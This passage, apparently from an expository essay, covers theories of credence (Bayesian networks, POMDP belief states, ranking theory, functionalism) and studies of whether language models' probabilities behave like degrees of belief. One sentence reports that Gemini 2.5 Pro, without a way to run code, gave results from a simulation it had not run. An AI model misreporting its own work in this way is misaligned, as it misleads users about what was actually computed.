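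Eriksson and Hájek concluded that degree of belief is a primitive notion, which philosophers should use without defining it in other terms. Hájek has since given up this view. Treating degree of belief as primitive leaves unexplained why it should be connected to action at all.

Other philosophers reduce credence to full belief. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz, 2025) defends the view that a credence is a thought about evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. If Amy has a credence of 0.5 that her package has arrived, she thinks its arrival is 50% probable on the evidence. The view gives a simple reason to obey the probability axioms. Someone who was 75% confident of a proposition and 75% confident of its negation would have thoughts that contradict each other.

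In the best-known objection, a mathematician tells Amy that the package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical statement is true, and she can't tell whether it is. She knows that her evidence settles the question, so the evidential probability must be 0 or 1. Her credence may still reasonably be 0.5, but she doesn't believe that the evidential probability is 0.5. Lennertz replies that she *accepts* that it is 0.5 for the purpose of deciding what to do, much as a builder may plan around a high estimate of costs without believing it. This answers the objection, but it makes some credences depend on an attitude weaker than belief.

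### Bayesian networks

An engineer can store probabilities in a program without settling what credences are in people. The harder problem is how many to store, because thirty yes-or-no questions produce more than a billion possible worlds, and a full joint distribution assigns a probability to each. Spohn (2009), in *A Survey of Ranking Theory*, credits Judea Pearl with showing in 1988 how to work with probabilities systematically without needing so many. Pearl used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each question is a node and arrows run to it from the questions it directly depends on.

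Suppose the nursing robot has four questions: whether the nurse did her round (R), whether the pills are in the drawer (D), whether the drawer is locked (L), and whether the camera reports pills in the drawer (C). One arrow runs from R to D, and two more run from D to L and to C. The joint distribution is then a product of small factors:

P(R, D, L, C) = P(R) × P(D | R) × P(L | D) × P(C | D)

| Factor | If the condition holds | If it does not |
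|---|---|---|
| P(R) | 0.8 (no condition) | |
| P(D given R) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| P(L given D) | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| P(C given D) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The probability that all four answers are yes is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.62. The network needs seven numbers instead of the fifteen needed for the full distribution. A network of thirty questions with at most three arrows into each needs no more than 240 numbers.

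To find its credence that the pills are in the drawer, the robot adds the probabilities of the two ways they could be there: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If it then finds the drawer locked, its credence rises to 0.91. Finding it locked also raises the robot's credence that the nurse did her round from 0.8 to 0.89, although no arrow runs in that direction. Like 0.76, most of the robot's credences don't appear in the table. They are tacit, like the sentences that a knowledge base can derive but doesn't contain.

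The network needs fewer probabilities because it assumes that some facts are irrelevant to others. In this network, once the robot knows where the pills are, learning about the nurse's round does not change its probability that the drawer is locked. If nurses also check the locks on their rounds, this assumption is false, and the robot will draw the wrong conclusions until someone adds an arrow from the round to the lock.

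### Belief states

The network describes a single moment, but a working robot has to keep its credences up to date while it acts and while the world changes. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six things:

- a finite set of states of the world
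- a set of actions
- a set of observations
- a reward for each action in each state
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o if action a has led to state s′

The agent can't see which state it is in. It keeps a belief state, b, which assigns a probability to every state, and a policy that chooses an action on the basis of b. After taking action a and observing o, it computes the new belief state b′:

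b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, O weights each prediction by how well it fits the observation, and the divisor makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose there are two states, and the robot's credence is 0.6 that the pills are in the drawer and 0.4 that they are in the cabinet. The robot waits ten minutes, then looks in the drawer. During the wait, a nurse moves the pills to the cabinet with probability 0.1 if they are in the drawer, and to the drawer with probability 0.2 if they are in the cabinet. The camera reports pills in the drawer with probability 0.8 if they are there and 0.1 if they aren't, because a similar box can look like them. This time it reports pills.

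| Step | Drawer | Cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Old belief state | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Prediction after ten minutes | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38 |
| Times the probability of the report | 0.62 × 0.8 = 0.496 | 0.38 × 0.1 = 0.038 |
| Divided by the sum, 0.534 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

An agent can also learn from not seeing what it is looking for. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent in a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the others look alike. The agent starts with equal credence in each of the three ordinary squares, and its attempts to move east succeed nine times in ten. If it tries to move east twice and doesn't see the goal either time, its credence that it is in the last square rises from 0.33 to 0.45 and then to 0.74.

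A robot has to represent how unsure it is so that it can ask for directions when it is lost, so storing only the most probable state isn't enough. If its model is correct, the robot doesn't also need a record of past observations, because the belief state already captures everything in them that would improve its predictions. But without that record, the robot can't trace its probabilities back to the observations behind them. If a technician reports that the camera was faulty all morning, the robot can't tell how much of its 0.93 came from the camera, unless its list of states distinguished working cameras from faulty ones.

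*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012) lists applications including robot navigation, spoken dialogue systems, medical treatment and the control of invasive species. But planning over belief states takes a lot of computation, and the basic method has to list every state separately. In *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations*, Boutilier and Poole try to reduce the computation by using structured representations.

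### Ignorance and balanced evidence

Suppose someone has tossed one coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads. A second coin is bent, and nobody has ever tossed it. She may well have a credence of 0.5 in heads for both and pay the same price for a bet on either, though she knows far more about the first coin.

A Bayesian can reply that the difference lies in how the credences respond to evidence. If she starts by treating all possible rates of heads for the bent coin as equally likely, ten heads in a row should raise her credence in an eleventh to 11/12. Her credence for the tested coin should barely move. This is a good reply, but it depends on a starting distribution, or prior, that is supposed to express ignorance. Spreading credence evenly gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. The drawer gets 1/2 if the options are "drawer" and "elsewhere", and 1/3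 if they are "drawer", "cabinet" and "kitchen". One of the standing objections to Bayesian methods that Sumpter lists is that there is no coherent way to choose such a prior.

Another response represents belief by a set of probabilities. For the tested coin the set contains only numbers near 0.5, and for the bent one it might contain every number between 0 and 1. The lowest number is the most she would pay for a bet on heads, and the highest is the least she would sell one for. But complete ignorance then never goes away. Suppose she sees evidence that is nine times as likely if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails. A prior credence of 0.5 that it favours heads becomes 0.9, but a prior of 0.1 becomes only 0.5, and every number strictly between 0 and 1 is the result of updating some prior in that range. If her set contained all of those numbers to begin with, it still does. To learn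 anything, she has to leave out the most extreme priors, and she needs a reason for where she sets the cutoff.

Dempster-Shafer functions, named after the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, assign weight to sets of possibilities as well as to single ones. If a porter says the pills are in the drawer, and the robot puts the chance that he is reliable at 0.7, it assigns 0.7 to "drawer" and leaves 0.3 on "drawer or cabinet". Its degree of belief is then 0.7 for the drawer and 0 for the cabinet. With no evidence, all the weight stays on "drawer or cabinet" and both degrees of belief are 0, while balanced evidence makes both 0.5.

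The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that Dempster's rule for combining sources can give strange results. In his example, one doctor gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The rule discards every combination that conflicts, which leaves only the tumour, with a degree of belief of 1. This happens largely because each doctor gave zero to the diagnosis the other thought most likely, and multiplying ordinary probabilities with the same zeros gives the same result.

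### Hypotheses that nobody listed

Conditionalization can never raise a credence of zero, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior, and any multiple of zero is zero. It also can't raise the credence of a hypothesis that is missing from the list.

Suppose the daughter's toddler has taken the pills and put them in her pushchair. The robot considers only the cabinet, the drawer and the kitchen, and starts with the daughter's credences. Its camera never reports pills that aren't there, but one time in ten it misses pills that are. After the robot searches all three places and finds nothing, each credence falls to a tenth of its value, and dividing by their sum returns all three to their starting values. The robot will search forever, concluding each time that the camera must have missed the pills. If the camera were perfect, finding the last place empty would have had a probability of zero,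 and the formula would divide by zero.

Adding the hypothesis "somewhere else", with a credence of 0.01, works much better. If the camera's misses are independent, this credence rises to 0.09 after one round of searching, 0.5 after two and 0.91 after three. But "somewhere else" implies little more than that the pills aren't in the usual places. The robot has no basis for estimating how probable a rattle from the pushchair would be if that hypothesis were true, so it can't learn much from hearing one.

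A poor model can also produce a probability of zero by itself. Sumpter describes a football fan who estimates the probability of a goal from the share of shots that have gone in. After two misses the fan's estimate is zero, but the third shot goes in. A Bayesian would spread credence over the possible scoring rates. Still, Sumpter reports that the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi have shown that Bayesian analysts in practice check their models against data and rebuild them when they fail. Conditionalization describes only what happens between rebuildings. Kaelbling and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the agent has a complete and correct model of the world.

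### Credence in logical truths

The probability axioms require a credence of 1 in every logical truth and, if q follows from p, a credence in q at least as high as in p. This is a numerical form of logical omniscience, and it extends to mathematics. Amy's credence of 0.5 in the mathematician's statement is therefore incoherent, although it is hard to see what else she should think before someone works out the answer.

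Her position even allows a Dutch book. She would sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and if it is true, she is certain to lose 50 cents. But the bookmaker can exploit this only if he has done the mathematics. Being open to a sure loss that nobody involved can detect looks more like ignorance than irrationality.

### The lottery paradox

If credences are the basic attitude, full belief could be credence above some threshold. The corresponding norm is the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, which holds that it is rational to believe whatever one rationally has a high enough credence in. The philosopher Henry Kyburg raised a difficulty for it in 1961. The difficulty arises, for example, with a threshold of 0.99 and a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, of which exactly one will win.

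1. It is rational to believe anything in which one rationally has a credence above 0.99.
2. For each ticket, it is rational to have a credence of 0.999 that it will lose.
3. So, for each ticket, it is rational to believe that it will lose.
4. If it is rational to believe each of several propositions, it is rational to believe all of them together.
5. So it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose.
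6. It is also rational to believe that one ticket will win.
7. So it is rational to believe a contradiction.

Raising the threshold to 0.9999 doesn't help, because the organisers can sell more tickets.

Kyburg gave up the principle that if it is rational to believe each of several statements, it is rational to believe their conjunction. The case of an author who writes in her preface that the book contains a mistake also suggests giving it up, since she can reasonably believe this while believing each statement in the book. But anyone who gives up the principle has to be careful about reasoning from many beliefs at once. If a conclusion requires 100 independent premises, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.37. An inference engine that treats each premise as true does not account for this accumulated uncertainty.

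A threshold of 1 also avoids the paradox, and Jackson cites philosophers who defend it. On the betting definition, though, believing that the pills are in the drawer would mean being willing to stake anything on it. Others let the threshold vary with what is at stake, so that a nurse can believe that a bottle contains aspirin until she meets a patient who is allergic to it. That fits how people talk, but whatever threshold below 1 applies on a given occasion, a large enough lottery could bring the paradox back.

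Dualists, including Jackson, hold that belief and credence are separate attitudes and neither reduces to the other. One suggestion is that believing something means ruling out small chances of error. A nurse who believes the pills are in the drawer stops considering other places, whereas someone with a lottery ticket keeps it until the draw, however sure she is that it will lose. Dualists have to explain how the two attitudes interact and which should guide action when they conflict.

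### Ranking theory

Spohn developed ranking theory in the 1980s to represent both full belief and its degrees. The theory gives each possibility a rank of 0 or higher, which measures how firmly a person disbelieves it. At least one possibility has rank 0. The rank of a proposition, written κ(A), is the lowest rank among the possibilities where it is true. A person believes A if κ(not-A) is greater than 0.

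A rational person who believes p and believes q now also believes "p and q". That conjunction is false in every possibility where p or q is false, so the rank of its negation is the lower of κ(not-p) and κ(not-q). If both are above 0, so is the lower one. The same holds for a stricter threshold, such as 5, but no probability threshold below 1 guarantees this.

In the lottery, some possibility must have rank 0. If the person treats all the tickets alike and is sure that one will win, then each ticket's winning has rank 0. So she doesn't believe that any particular ticket will lose, and no contradiction follows. This agrees with many people's intuition about lotteries, but the same reasoning has less appealing consequences elsewhere. If a nurse is sure that exactly one of the 1,000 bottles on a shelf has the wrong label, and has no reason to suspect one more than another, she can't believe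 any of the labels.

Ranks also change with evidence. Spohn's example is Tweetie, a stock character in artificial intelligence research, who might be a bird or a car for all we know.

| | Bird, not penguin | Bird and penguin | Neither | Penguin, not bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can fly | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Cannot fly | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The rank of B given A is κ(A and B) − κ(A). Given that Tweetie is a bird, the rank of "cannot fly" is 1, so one believes it can fly. Given that Tweetie is a penguin, the rank of "can fly" is 4 − 1 = 3, so one believes it can't.

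People learn new evidence with different degrees of firmness. In one of Spohn's examples, a person might learn that there are tigers in the Amazon from a sensationalist newspaper, from an article in *Nature* or by going there and seeing them. If someone learns with firmness 5 that Tweetie is a penguin, she lowers all the penguin ranks by 1, so that the lowest is 0, and raises all the others by 5. She now believes that Tweetie is a penguin, that it is a bird and that it can't fly. Later evidence of equal weight against Tweetie being a penguin can cancel the change exactly. Ordinary conditionalization doesn't allow this, because it gives the evidence a credence of 1.

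Ranking theory therefore provides a measure of how firmly a person holds each belief and a rule for changing it, both of which AGM lacked. But somebody has to supply the initial ranks, as with a Bayesian's priors, and Spohn calls his own choice for Tweetie arbitrary though plausible. Because ranks apply to sets of possibilities, the theory also still assumes logical omniscience.

Ranks don't replace probabilities either, and Spohn thinks it implausible that any single account could serve every purpose. For each ticket in a ten-ticket lottery, winning and losing both have rank 0. The ranks are the same in a million-ticket lottery, so a robot that had only ranks couldn't tell which lottery's tickets were worth more.

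## Whether a language model's numbers are degrees of belief

Engineers who build a Bayesian network decide what each number in it stands for. Language models also produce several kinds of numbers that look like credences, and a researcher can choose among them, but nobody decided what they stand for.

### Four numbers for one question

Suppose a user gives a language model a page of nurses' notes and asks whether the patient's pills are in the drawer. A researcher who wants to know the model's credence could measure any of the four quantities below. The values are invented.

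| Quantity | How the researcher gets it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read off the probability of "Yes" as the first token of the answer | 0.55 |
| Share of samples | Run the prompt 100 times and count the answers that put the pills in the drawer | 0.80 |
| Stated probability | Ask the model for a probability and read its reply | 0.70 |
| Value from activations | Apply a probe, a small classifier that researchers have trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations | 0.90 |

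The four numbers can differ even if the researcher makes no mistake. The network also gives some probability to "Probably" and "The" as first tokens, and many answers that begin with "The" go on to put the pills in the drawer. The share of samples includes those answers, but it depends on the temperature setting. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so all 100 answers would agree. The stated probability is text that the network generates, so if the network gives "70%" a probability of 0.4 and "80%" a probability of 0.3, another run may well produce a different figure. The probe's value depends on the examples used to train it.

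Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, conclude from earlier work that a language model has no single probability for an answer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that probes estimated the hidden facts of strategic games more accurately than the models' own statements did. *BASIL* (2025) sets the problem aside by using "belief" only for the probabilities a model gives on request, without assuming that any internal state matches them.

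### Probabilities of words

The token probability has an advantage as a candidate, since the network computes it whether or not anyone asks, but it is the probability of a word rather than of a state of the world. Suppose a story says that a nurse moved the pills from the cabinet to the drawer while the patient slept, and ends with "The patient woke up and said that the pills were in the". A good model will give "cabinet" a high probability because that is what the patient would say, which doesn't show that the model has a high credence that the pills are in the cabinet. Several words can also describe the same state of the world. If the pills are in the drawer of the nightstand, "drawer" and "nightstand" are both correct, so the probability is split between them.

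In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured the probabilities that language models assign to endings such as "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" after the words "My favourite author is". No fact about the world makes either ending correct unless the model has a favourite author. They acknowledge that such probabilities may be a poor proxy for the beliefs that guide action.

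A yes-or-no question avoids some of these difficulties, because "yes" and "no" correspond to different states of the world. Researchers can then check whether the answers to related questions are consistent.

### Tests of the probability axioms

Li and colleagues took 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, only one of which applies. For 100 of the texts, the labels were that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. This gave 480 pairs of probabilities, and each pair should sum to 1.

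With Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with public weights, the probabilities of a statement and its negation missed summing to 1 by 0.293 on average when the researchers read the probability of the first token, and by 0.122 when they asked the model to state a probability. The first-token probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, while the stated probabilities tended to sum to slightly more than 1. The model therefore looks too reluctant to say yes by the first measure and too ready by the second. Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, missed by only 0.064, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

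Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of future events. They tested the same rule about negations and two others, with ten scenarios for each. An event can't be more probable than another that it implies, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke all three when each question had its own conversation:

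| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | 55% |
| Will Russia hold at least 70% of Donbass when October 2026 ends? | 60% | Will it hold at least 75%? | 80% |
| Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll from it reach four figures? | 10% |

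When the researchers asked the related questions in separate conversations, the models failed more than half of the scenarios in almost every test. With the questions in one conversation, Gemini failed only 10% of the scenarios, and Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open-weight model, failed one in thirty.

The rates for separate conversations are probably somewhat too high. The researchers counted any discrepancy, however small, and sampled each answer at a temperature of 0.7, so asking the same question twice could also have produced two different numbers. A few of the descriptions they treated as equivalent also differ in meaning. For example, they paired Nvidia's share price closing below $100 with it dipping under $100, but a share can dip during the day and recover by the close. But sampling can't explain the incoherence in Qwen's first-token probabilities, because Li and colleagues read those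 directly from the network's output.

Filbry and colleagues think that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no persistent representation shared across conversations. Within one conversation, a model that has written "50%" for a claim can subtract that figure from 100% when asked about the claim's negation. The two answers are then coherent, but the second is little evidence of any credence the model had beforehand.

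Other tests have produced mixed results. In 2024, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* found that models' judgments often departed from the axioms in systematic ways that resembled people's. Li and colleagues cite a later comparison in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* tests the law of total probability, by which an estimate for a whole population should equal the weighted average of the estimates for its subgroups. Models often broke this law, and averaging their subgroup estimates gave better answers than asking about the population directly. Evidently, the direct question did not elicit all the relevant information that the models could supply group by group.

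### Updating on evidence

Imran and colleagues tested updating with a version of Bayes' theorem that compares two hypotheses:

P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x) = [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)] × [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Here c₁ might be "Jane Austen", c₂ "William Shakespeare", and x the sentence "I prefer reading social observers". The researchers measured every term as a probability of text. They then compared how much x changed the odds between the two authors with how much it should have changed them, given the model's own likelihoods. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the actual and expected changes ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion weights, and it generally rose with model size. All the models changed the odds too little. For the largest Llama model they tabulate, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten multiplied them by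 about three.

These models had only been pretrained, and results differ in other set-ups. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, overreacted to new experimental data. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that models updated on coin flips in a broadly Bayesian way, and that most of their errors came from poor starting probabilities.

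Filbry and colleagues tested how much reasoning helps. They gave models invented classes of protein, a prior probability for each class, and formulas for how likely each experimental result was. After one result in a four-class example, the correct probabilities were 0.967 for the class Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 with reasoning turned off, but worked through the calculation and got both numbers right with reasoning on. A harder version required numerical simulation. Without a way to run code, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from a simulation it had not run, and gave 0.847 to a class whose true probability was about 0.26. When allowed to run Python, it wrote a working simulation and gave 0.266.

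Current models can therefore do Bayesian calculations well, given the right tools. But the prompt supplied the priors and likelihoods, so the test provides little evidence about the models' own credences. A student can solve an exam question about a bag of coloured balls without believing that the bag exists. The researchers' other test, a game of Twenty Questions about animals, is more relevant because they compared each update with the model's own estimates of how likely each answer is for each animal. Reasoning improved consistency there too, and Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

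In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to incorporate evidence and measured how far each deviated from a Bayesian update (its "information processing gap"). Some methods were nearly Bayesian and others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, but the rules of thumb often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. If a model greatly overestimates how often a disease causes a fever, applying Bayes' theorem exactly will carry that error into the diagnosis, while a cruder method may happen to offset it.

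### The martingale test

Someone who updates by conditionalization can't expect her credence to go up on average, because if she did, she would already have reason to raise it. Suppose the nursing robot has a credence of 0.6 that the pills are in the drawer, and its camera reports pills with probability 0.8 if they are there and 0.1 if they aren't. The probability of a report is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. A report would raise the credence to 0.923, and no report would lower it to 0.25. The average of these two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.52 × 0.923 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.6, the credence the robot started with.

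Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale. If θₙ is the estimate after n observations, then:

E[θₙ₊₁ | the first n observations] = θₙ

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied this test to multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly in one context, where it could see its earlier answers, and computed its probability for each option before every new answer. Averaged over many runs, these probabilities should stay where they began, but they drifted for roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The drift shrank when the researchers first put five independently drawn answers into the prompt, and also when they fine-tuned models to keep their probabilities steady.

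A steady average is necessary for a martingale but doesn't prove that there is one. The average may also level off for reasons that have little to do with the question. Kim and colleagues suggest that the accumulated answers summarise the model's uncertainty, and that this summary then influences the next answer. But if a model merely copied the mix of earlier answers, its average would level off in the same way.

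### Belief states in small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for credences inside networks. They trained small transformers on sequences produced by hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token with each move. For these sequences, they could calculate exactly what an ideal Bayesian observer would believe.

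One of their illustrations is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who knows this rule but not the process's position in the cycle starts with a credence of 1/3 for each position. If she then sees a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, so her credence is 2/3 that a random digit comes next and 1/3 that a 0 does. If the next token is also a 1, it must be the random digit, so she is certain that a 0 follows. These credences are the same kind of belief state that a robot keeps in a POMDP, except that the observer takes no actions.

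Three credences that sum to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For another three-state process, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer to predict this process's next token, recorded 64 activations from its final layer for every input, and fitted a linear map from them to the observer's three credences. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and held for inputs they had not used to fit the map. It disappeared when they shuffled the credences among the inputs.

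In a third process, many different belief states lead to the same next-token prediction, but the network's activations, taken across all layers, still distinguished them. Distances between the ideal belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while differences in next-token predictions explained 31%. So a network trained to predict the next token also kept information about later tokens.

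The experiments used three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They did not test whether the network computes its states by Bayesian updating. Shai and colleagues expect that for natural language the full set of credences would be too large to fit in the activations, so a model would have to compress it.

A more basic limit is that the hidden states belong to whatever process produces the text. For human writing, that process includes the writers, with their knowledge, aims and mistakes. Suppose a network is trained on the diaries of patients who never learn that a nurse has moved their pills. It would need to track where each patient thinks the pills are, but it could predict the diaries perfectly without any information about where the pills really are. Facts about the world do affect what people write, so a language model will pick up many of them, but a credence about what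 produced a text still differs from a credence about what the text describes.

### Training on Bayesian examples

Researchers have also tried to train models to update properly. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes one method, fine-tuning a model on examples from an ideal Bayesian program. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined what such fine-tuning changes inside a model.

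The task has five rounds. In each, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user whose preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time it doesn't know, and then learns which flight the user prefers. The researchers compared two fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 9B, one trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and the other on the flights that users preferred. The first copy's recommendations matched the program's 84% of the time and the second's 69%, while the original model's matched at close to the one-third rate expected by chance. This measure favours the copy trained on the program's recommendations. Still, a likely reason for the difference is that the program's recommendations reflect only the evidence so far, while the user's choice in the first round reflects preferences that nobody could yet have inferred.

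The researchers could use probes to read the program's credences about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both copies, more accurately in the one with Bayesian training. Implanting a different starting belief in that copy partly changed its recommendations. Transplanting its beliefs into the other copy made that copy agree with the program more often, though still less often than the Bayesian copy did. But the accuracy of the probes on a copy did not predict how closely its choices followed the program's. For one narrow subject, Bayesian training seems to have given the model states that carry information about the user and that the model partly uses.

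Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rewarded models for stating accurate probabilities. This improved the stated probabilities but not necessarily the models' decisions. Rewarding decisions as well improved both, but the gains depended on using the same question format in training and testing. People can ordinarily use what they believe however a question is put, so the improvement looks more like skill at one kind of exercise than a change in credence.

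### From incoherent numbers to no beliefs

It is tempting to conclude from the failed tests that language models have no beliefs. The argument would run:

1. Credences obey the probability axioms.
2. The numbers that language models produce do not.
3. So those numbers are not credences.
4. So language models have no beliefs.

The first premise holds only if coherence is part of what makes something a credence. If the probability axioms are norms, violating them makes someone's credences faulty but is no evidence that the person lacks credences. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes a similar point, that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent as probabilities. If credences had to be coherent, the argument would also count against people, whose probability judgments are often incoherent.

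Whether the second premise is true depends on which of the four numbers one measures, in which model, and whether one measures it in one conversation or several. The last step is also weak, because a full belief doesn't need a number. A knowledge base contains no probabilities, but a representationalist can still compare its sentences to beliefs.

Passing the tests would not establish that a model has beliefs, either. A spreadsheet with p in one column and 1 − p in the next always satisfies the negation rule, but it has no beliefs.

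Incoherence does matter when it is large, and some kinds matter more than others. Gemini's 3% and 10% for the same death toll suggest that the number depends partly on the wording, whereas a credence is supposed to be in a proposition, however it is worded. One could still say that the model has a vague credence, somewhere between 3% and 10%, as many epistemologists allow that people can. If rewording the question moved the answer anywhere from 5% to 95%, we could not call it a degree of belief. The size of these shifts is therefore more informative than the number of violations, but Filbry and colleagues deliberately counted only violations.

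## Belief as a functional role

A functionalist can explain why a spreadsheet with p in one column and 1 − p in the next has no credences, however coherent its numbers are. Events in the world don't change the numbers unless somebody types in new ones, and the numbers don't guide any action.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that a mental state's type depends on the role it plays in the system it belongs to, not on its internal constitution. The role consists of the state's causal relations to sensory stimulation, behaviour and other mental states. Behaviourists tried to leave out the relations to other mental states, but these matter because the same belief can lead to different behaviour depending on what a person wants. In the encyclopedia's example, Gene may believe that it is going to rain and still not take an umbrella,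 because he enjoys singing in the rain.

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents.

| | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone inserts a nickel | Do nothing; go to S2 | Release a Coke; go to S1 |
| Someone inserts a dime | Release a Coke; stay in S1 | Release a Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

S2 amounts to being five cents in credit. It could be the position of a lever or a charge in a circuit, since all that matters is how it relates to the coins, the Cokes and S1. Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, suggested that a person's mental states are the states in a much larger table of this kind. But each state in such a table is a state of the whole machine, whereas a nurse has many beliefs at once. Most functionalists now use a method from David Lewis's *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*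 (1972).

### Lewis's definition

Lewis compares mental terms to the names in a detective's story. The detective announces that X, Y and Z murdered Mr Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. Nobody has heard these names before, but the story gives each a role. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard are the only three people who did all this, then X is Plum.

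Everyday psychology, on this view, is a similar story. It consists of platitudes that everyone knows about what causes mental states and what they cause in turn. A toy version for belief and desire might have four:

1. If something happens in front of a person's open eyes in good light, the person tends to believe that it has happened.
2. A person who believes p, and believes that if p then q, tends to believe q.
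3. A person who has gone all day without water tends to want to drink.
4. A person who wants q, and believes that doing a will bring q about, tends to do a.

Joining them with "and" gives one long sentence, T(belief, desire). Lewis then replaces each mental term with a variable wherever it occurs, which gives T(X, Y), and adds that something fits:

∃X ∃Y T(X, Y)

There are two relations between people and propositions, X and Y, that fit the following pattern. When something happens in front of a person's open eyes in good light, the person tends to come to stand in X to the proposition that it is happening. Someone who stands in X to p and to "if p then q" tends to stand in X to q. Someone who has gone all day without water tends to stand in Y to the proposition that they drink. Someone who stands in Y to q, and in X to the proposition that doing a will bring q about, tends to do a.

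Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, who also explained credences by bets. It contains words we already understand, such as "eyes" and "water", but no mental terms. If exactly one pair of relations fits it, belief is the first of the pair. The nurse believes that the pills are in the drawer if she stands in this relation to that proposition. Belief and desire appear in each other's roles, but the definition isn't circular, because it defines both at once.

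Singling out belief would take more than four platitudes, and some of those on a full list are probably false. Lewis therefore lets each term name whatever fits the platitudes best, as long as the fit is close enough and nothing else fits equally well. If nothing fits closely enough, "belief" names nothing, which is roughly what eliminativists such as Churchland expect.

Suppose scientists find that a certain kind of neural state fills X's place in people. One can then identify belief with that neural state, as Lewis does, or with the more abstract property of having some state that fills the place. The abstract version suits computer scientists better, since a nurse and a robot could then literally share a belief. Lewis later wrote in *Reduction of Mind* that he didn't know whether he was a functionalist, because people disagreed so much about the term.

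Psychofunctionalists take the functional roles of mental states from cognitive science instead of common sense. If experiments show that people store beliefs in separate fragments, then part of a belief's role is to combine slowly with beliefs in other fragments. This approach allows distinctions that common-sense platitudes could not supply, and it drops any everyday state for which scientists find no evidence. The encyclopedia's example is buyer's regret. The scientific roles may end up so far from the everyday ones that the theory is no longer about belief.

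### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) held that describing a machine in terms of beliefs is legitimate when the description expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. He considered it useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

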